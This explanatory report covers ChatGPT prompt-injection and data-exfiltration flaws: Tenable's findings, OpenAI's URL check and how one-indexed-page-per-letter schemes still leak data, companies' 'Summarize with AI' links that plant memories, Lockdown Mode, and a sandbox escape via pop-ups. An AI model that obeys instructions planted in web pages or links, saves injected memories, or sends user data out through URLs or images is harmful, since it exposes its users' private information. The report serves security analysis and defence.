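On 28 January 2026, OpenAI described a different kind of check and gave two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. First, many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first domain can miss the real destination. Second, a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. OpenAI doesn't name Bing or Tenable, but the first reason exactly matches Tenable's bypass.

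The new check tests whether the exact address was already public. OpenAI runs a crawler that records addresses on the open web and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the crawler has recorded an address, ChatGPT may load it automatically. If it hasn't, ChatGPT has to look for another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation and must decide whether to open it.

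This rule stops ChatGPT from silently loading an address it has just built from private data. If ChatGPT follows a planted instruction to add "Leeds" to the end of an attacker's address, the crawler will normally never have encountered the resulting address. Rehberger's Azure method fails for the same reason. A Bing tracking link no longer passes just because it is on bing.com, but it could still pass if the crawler had found that exact link on a public page.

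The rule does not stop ChatGPT from choosing among addresses that are all public. According to Embrace the Red, OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, says an attacker can still leak data with one indexed address per letter. Getting pages indexed is not a serious obstacle. Rehberger notes that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 suitable pages already, and Tenable's search experiment showed that OpenAI's crawler picked up a site made for the purpose.

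OpenAI says in its post that the safeguard aims to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data "through the URL itself". This is accurate for the text of the address, but too strong if it means everything that a request can reveal. Each request can still leak a small amount, which depends on how many of the attacker's pages are indexed. Rehberger suggests that an attacker could use thousands. With a page for each of 1,000 towns, one request would reveal where the user lives. Leaking a long email would still take many requests, which would give OpenAI more chances to notice.

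Rehberger proposes that ChatGPT keep a copy of each page for a few minutes or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Either measure would disrupt Tenable's "Hello", which needs the L page twice, but would not stop Babo's numbered links, which use each address only once. Babo's method does require the attacker to get hundreds of pages indexed instead of a few dozen. A limit on the number of automatic requests, like the one Rehberger suggested for images in 2023, would restrict both methods more directly.

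As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats any address in the user's own message as safe for the rest of the session. If so, Schwartzman's attack could still get past the link check, because the user pastes the attacker's addresses into the chat. The check also does little against phishing, since a malicious page can be public and indexed.

It is unclear when the rule took effect. Rehberger dates the new version of url_safe to around August 2025 and says that it stopped the attacks he had presented. But Radware's fixed links worked in late September, and Tenable showed its comment attack on GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. These attacks may have worked because the crawler had already recorded the researchers' pages, or because OpenAI had not yet applied the check everywhere. Rehberger considers incomplete use of the check a continuing risk, because every team at OpenAI that builds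 a feature has to know about it and use it.

Anthropic's chatbot Claude had a similar weakness. Its tool for fetching web pages could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul exploited those links with a website that told Claude to find the user's profile by clicking through the alphabet, with each page generating links for the next letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it removed the tool's ability to follow links on fetched pages.

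## What did OpenAI fix, and how serious were the flaws?

Public records show a fix for only one of the seven flaws, the one that let a link submit a prompt automatically. The main evidence is the correspondence logs in Tenable's four advisories, which give only Tenable's account.

| Advisory | Flaw | Full report sent | Severity | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRA-2025-06 | url_safe bypass with Bing links | 10 December 2024 | Medium | No fix |
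| TRA-2025-11 | Memory injection through SearchGPT | 30 December 2024 | Medium | No fix |
| TRA-2025-12 | Injection through search results | 30 December 2024 | Medium | No fix |
| TRA-2025-22 | One-click link | 15 April 2025 | High | First fix in April 2025, further changes by 11 July |

The memory advisory also covers blog comments and conversation injection. None of the four covers the code-block bug that hid instructions from the user.

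### Reaching OpenAI

Tenable emailed OpenAI on 10 December 2024 to ask for a security contact. It then sent a full report of the url_safe bypass, which OpenAI acknowledged the same day.

The memory flaw was harder to report. When Tenable asked for a contact on 23 December, an automatic reply directed it to Bugcrowd. On 30 December OpenAI referred Tenable to Bugcrowd twice more, the second time after Tenable explained it could not use the platform. OpenAI wrote that its bug bounty programme was "the only way for us to assist you". Later that day an OpenAI employee confirmed that Tenable already had the right email address, and Tenable sent its report there.

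This delayed Tenable by a week over Christmas, but the wait afterwards was much longer. OpenAI added another person to the conversation on 3 January 2025. Tenable then asked about the memory flaw six times by mid-March, and its log contains no reply. OpenAI replied about the search flaw, but only to say that it was looking into it or would ask the relevant teams. Tenable published its advisory on the search flaw on 24 March, twelve weeks after its full report, with no fix in place.

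### The one-click link

OpenAI responded much faster to the one-click flaw. Tenable reported it on 15 April 2025, and a week later OpenAI had rolled out a fix to 1% of users. The fix reached everyone on 30 April, but on 6 May Tenable noticed that the problem persisted. Two days later, OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas, and Tenable suggested some.

Tenable planned to publish on 14 July, 90 days after its report, a common deadline in security research. On 11 July OpenAI replied that it had improved its link check and added protections against automatic submission, based on the *sec-fetch-site* header.

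Browsers attach this header to a request so a website can tell where the request came from. The value is *cross-site* if an unrelated website started the request, and *same-origin* or *same-site* if it came from the site itself or a closely related address. It is *none* if no website was involved, for instance if the user typed the address or opened a bookmark. Code on a web page can't change the value.

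ChatGPT can therefore recognise a prompt that arrives through a link on someone else's website. It could then put the prompt in the message box and wait for the user to send it, though the advisory doesn't describe OpenAI's exact rule. The header doesn't indicate whether the prompt is hostile. This check may also miss a link in a desktop email program, because the browser may treat that link like an address the user typed.

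The one-click flaw may have been easier to fix because OpenAI could change automatic submission, a website feature, without altering how its models respond to text. That does not explain why there is no recorded fix for the Bing bypass, since url_safe also ran outside the model.

### What still worked in November 2025

Tenable wrote in its November report that it had worked with OpenAI to fix "some of the vulnerabilities", but did not say which ones. SecurityWeek and TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* also reported that OpenAI had fixed some of the problems.

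Tenable's screenshots give a better idea of which flaws remained after the July changes. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so those changes had not stopped any attack that worked on GPT-5.

| Finding | Fix on record by November 2025 | Evidence from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Injection through a blog comment | None | Worked in two demonstrations |
| Injection through search | None | Worked in one demonstration |
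| One-click link | April and July 2025 | Disputed |
| url_safe bypass | General improvement to the check in July 2025 | Worked in two demonstrations |
| Conversation injection | None | Worked in one demonstration |
| Hidden text | None | Worked in one demonstration |
| Memory injection | None | No demonstration |

The dispute over the one-click link comes from ThreatCluster's *Multiple ChatGPT Security Bugs Allow Rampant Data Theft*, a copy of an article Jai Vijayan wrote for the security news site Dark Reading. Vijayan lists the one-click flaw among those that still worked on GPT-5. If he is right, OpenAI's second fix was also incomplete. But Tenable's report says only that "several" flaws persisted, and it doesn't show a one-click test labeled as GPT-5. Vijayan also says that Tenable reported the issues in April, which is true only of the one-click flaw.

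Tenable told Dark Reading that it had trouble reproducing some of the flaws, while others persisted. A failed attempt does not prove that OpenAI fixed the flaw, because a model's answers vary and OpenAI often changes its models. One prompt may stop working when a reworded version would still succeed.

An unchanged advisory is equally weak evidence that a flaw still works. The logs in the three advisories that list no fix end in March 2025, and Tenable may not have updated them. For example, the advisory on the Bing bypass still lists no solution, although OpenAI's 2026 link check no longer relies on a list of trusted domains.

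OpenAI did not immediately respond to Dark Reading's request for comment and does not appear to have made a public statement about HackedGPT since. Nobody appears to have published a retest of the seven findings.

Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, the May 2026 research on fake security alerts, comes closest to a retest of the phishing demonstration. However, Permiso used a Firefox feature that passes a page's text to ChatGPT, so its results don't show whether Tenable's original method still worked. ChatGPT displayed the fake alerts and also loaded the attacker's images, which revealed the user's IP address and the time of the answer. Permiso did not extract any memories or messages this way.

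OpenAI first marked Permiso's report as not reproducible, citing insufficient detail. Permiso sent a fuller version, which was marked "not applicable" and later "duplicate". The last label suggests OpenAI already had a report of the same problem.

### Were the flaws critical?

None of Tenable's four advisories uses the security rating "critical", which is normally the level above "high". The press release that KBI.Media reprinted, however, calls all seven findings critical.

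The press release also claims more than the demonstrations show. It says that attackers could steal data from connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive, but none of the four demonstrations involves a connected service. Such theft was possible, since ZombieAgent, a separate attack by another company, Radware, worked through Gmail. The press release also says that simply asking a question could make ChatGPT leak private data, but Tenable's search demonstration does not show this.

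Some of the press repeated these claims. *Seven critical ChatGPT flaws expose users to data theft risks* (Williams, 2025) called all seven findings "critical" and mentioned the possible theft of Gmail and Google Drive data.

Bernstein defended the stronger language to Dark Reading, saying that medium and high vulnerabilities "can be chained together to create a critical severity situation". This is a reasonable way to judge severity, because separate ratings leave out the harm that flaws such as the Bing bypass and conversation injection can do together.

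But that is a reason to call the complete attack critical, not each of the seven findings. In the press release, Bernstein himself says that individually they "seem small".

A chain is also less likely to succeed than any one of its steps. In the comment attack, SearchGPT has to follow the planted comment, the user has to send another message, ChatGPT has to follow the hidden instruction, and the images have to load. If each of these happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, the attack would work only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Tenable published no success rates, so the 80% is only an illustration, and it is hard to say how serious the chain was in practice.

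Memory injection has the strongest case for a high rating because its effects last beyond a single conversation, but Tenable rated it medium and the one-click link high. Bernstein told Dark Reading that the zero-click and one-click flaws were the most dangerous for non-technical users because they require no special action, but Tenable had rated the zero-click search flaw medium too. Its advisories don't explain how it arrived at these ratings.

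### Evidence of real use

Bernstein thought a well-funded group could use the flaws against many people at once. He considered a simpler attack more realistic for an ordinary user. Someone might plant comments on product reviews to make ChatGPT add a phishing link to its answer or remember that the user prefers a particular product.

Companies soon tried something similar to his first example, using links instead of comments. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained the request for a summary that the user expected, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included instructions to save complete marketing copy in the assistant's memory.

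Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", that let a website easily add such a button.

This is the same basic method as Tenable's one-click example, in which a link contained an instruction for ChatGPT to save a rule in its memory. Microsoft lists ChatGPT's *q* parameter among the link formats that can carry these prompts. OpenAI's protection against automatic submission would probably help little here, because someone who clicks a button for a summary wants to send the prompt and may not read it to the end.

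Microsoft counted attempts to change an assistant's memory, but it did not report how many people clicked the links or how many memories changed. It also gave no separate figures for ChatGPT. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The worst outcomes it describes, such as a small business losing its reserves on cryptocurrency after biased advice, are hypothetical. Microsoft also sells security products, and its report explains how customers can use them to search for these links.

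Microsoft found covert advertising and gives no example of a prompt that tried to steal data. Every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers. Microsoft compares the technique to adware, which shows people ads they did not agree to.

Tenable does not report any case of a criminal using the attacks it described. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because the attacks are hard for victims to notice. OpenAI could look for signs of them more easily, but it does not appear to have published any findings.

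### Lockdown Mode

In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's contact with external systems. It launched on 13 February 2026 for organisations on certain plans, including ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

Lockdown Mode works mainly by switching features off, so for those features protection does not depend on whether the model recognises an attack. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, it makes these changes:

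- ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of visiting the live sites.
- ChatGPT may not display images in its regular answers or retrieve them from the web.
- Deep Research and Agent Mode, which carry out longer tasks for the user, are unavailable.
- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and users can't let code from its Canvas workspace access the network.
- On personal accounts, ChatGPT loses live access to external services where this conflicts with the mode's protections.

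Tenable's comment and memory attacks both used images to send data out, so Lockdown Mode should stop them at the last step. It might not stop the phishing attack, in which ChatGPT gives the user a malicious link to click. OpenAI does not list ordinary links among the features it disables, and a stored copy of a page can contain a hostile comment just as the live page can.

OpenAI says Lockdown Mode does not stop prompt injections from appearing in the content ChatGPT reads. An instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. The mode also doesn't change how memory works, so such an instruction could presumably still make ChatGPT save a memory. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and a memory planted earlier could then affect that chat without the mode's restrictions.

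Organisations can let employees use some connected apps in Lockdown Mode, but OpenAI advises against letting ChatGPT write to an app if an attacker might be able to see the result. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI expects the mode to reduce the risk of data theft substantially, but does not guarantee that it will prevent all theft.

In its February announcement, OpenAI said that most users did not need the setting. Its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, recommended it for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. Willison (2026) concluded from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI also said in the announcement that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address some risks of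 network-connected features, which supports Willison's conclusion.

The security company Check Point later found a way around Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the flaw was in a feature that previews web page code inside ChatGPT. The preview normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that can't contact outside servers without the user's consent. Check Point found that pop-up windows could escape the sandbox.

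An attacker could exploit this through a crafted prompt, a shared conversation or a malicious custom version of ChatGPT. In the desktop app, the attack could send out the user's messages without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and The Hacker News published Check Point's findings on 5 November, exactly a year after Tenable's report.
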